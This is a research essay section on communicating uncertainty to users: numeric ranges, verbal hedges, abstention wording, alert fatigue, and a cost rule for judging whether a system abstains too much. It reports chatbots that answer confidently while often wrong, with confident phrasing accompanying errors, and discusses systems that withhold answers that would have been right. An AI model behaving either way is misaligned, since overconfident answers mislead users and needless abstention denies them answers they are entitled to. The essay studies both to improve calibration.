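Reporting uncertainty as a range of numbers appears to reduce people's trust very little. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements that a figure might be somewhat higher or lower, rather than from ranges.

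This evidence is closer to credal sets than the work on lists is, because the uncertainty was about facts that were already settled but imperfectly known. But the ranges were for quantities like the number of people out of work, and a range for a probability is harder to understand. The source was also an official body or a news organisation, which readers may trust for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot.

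Readers also make assumptions about how likely each value in a range is, which a credal set does not specify. In three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) asked people how likely they thought the different values in a range were. Answers varied widely. People who were good with numbers tended to imagine a bell curve, with the middle values most likely, and adding a best estimate to the range made that reading more common. The results were similar for ranges of probabilities and ranges of outcomes.

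After six heads in ten tosses, the relative-likelihood set at α = 0.147 runs from 0.30 to 0.85. A reader who imagines a bell curve over that range will take the chance of heads to be close to the middle, about 0.58. This does little harm because the best-fitting value is 0.6. But for the untested coin, the same reader will take "0% to 100%" to mean "about 50%", which is the kind of single number the range was supposed to replace. In that case, it would be better to write that there are no data than to print the range.

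### Verbal hedges

Assistants mostly express doubt in words, which are much vaguer than numerical ranges. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on how people use such words. Speakers and listeners take "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Listeners also assume a higher probability when the outcome is worse, for example when a doctor says that deafness, rather than insomnia, is possible. Earlier studies found that people tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words but receiving it in numbers.

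Assistants often answer without hedging. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Ulmer and colleagues also analysed five commercial models and found that the models varied widely in how well their hedges matched their accuracy, and that for some, confident phrases tended to accompany wrong answers.

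Well-chosen hedges can help people. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge, participants agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers, mainly because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

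Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimate how accurate a model's answers are when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

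Both experiments concern a single level of confidence. A hedge such as "I'm not sure" could describe a coin known to be fair or one that has never been tested. The results support telling users about doubt, but they do not show whether users benefit from knowing its source.

### Reactions to abstention

The wording of an abstention affects what the user does next. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi and colleagues (2022) studied people who labelled wildlife images with a system that deferred to them on hard ones. People did best when the system told them it had deferred but didn't show its guess. A doubtful guess seems to sway people even when it comes with a warning. This is an argument against the common compromise in which an assistant says it doesn't know and then offers its best guess.

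The result is also a problem for shortlists. A list of two labels is a partial abstention that still shows people the model's guesses, so those who would have thought of a third label may stop looking. Whether the list helps or harms probably depends on how often it contains the right answer.

Warnings lose their effect when they are too frequent. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug-safety alerts in hospital computer systems and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often sensible. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. Making false alarms slightly rarer had no clear effect on whether they followed the advice they received. Adding the probability of frost made them more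 likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

None of this gives a rate of abstention at which users start ignoring a system, and a single rate is unlikely to fit every task. But an operator can use the cost rule to test whether a system abstains too much. A system with a penalty of κ should withhold an answer only if its chance of being right may be below κ/(1 + κ). The operator can record the withheld answers and check a sample of them. If they are right more often than κ/(1 + κ), the system is abstaining too much, and a user who learns to ignore it is being reasonable.

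The five-adapter system from the previous section would fail this test on some questions. When it allowed for answers it had never written out, it withheld more answers, and about four in five of those would have been right. The threshold is one in two at κ = 1 but rises to four in five at κ = 4, where withholding those answers would do about as well as giving them.

### Choosing α and wording the result

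Whoever builds the system should choose α, since the choice requires labelled cases and α means nothing to most users. In the earlier experiments, the same α gave very different coverage on different data, so copying a value such as 0.8 from a paper doesn't help. A builder can instead collect cases from the setting where people will use the system, and lower α until the shortlists contain the right answer often enough. This check uses ordinary labels, so it tests the shortlists but not the probabilities behind them. The user, or someone who knows how bad a mistake would be for the user, should set κ.

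At κ = 4, a system abstains for both inputs B and C from the earlier sections, but a bare "I don't know" would hide the difference between them. For B, it could write, "Negative in about seven cases out of ten. More data of this kind would not make the answer much more certain." For C, it could write, "There are no data on cases like this one, so the answer could be either." A user who reads the first message can weigh a known risk, while one who reads the second has reason to get a test or ask someone else.

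These messages are only as reliable as the set of models they are based on. If every model in the class gave all inputs the same probability, the message for C would be "positive in about six cases out of ten", worded as confidently as the message for B.
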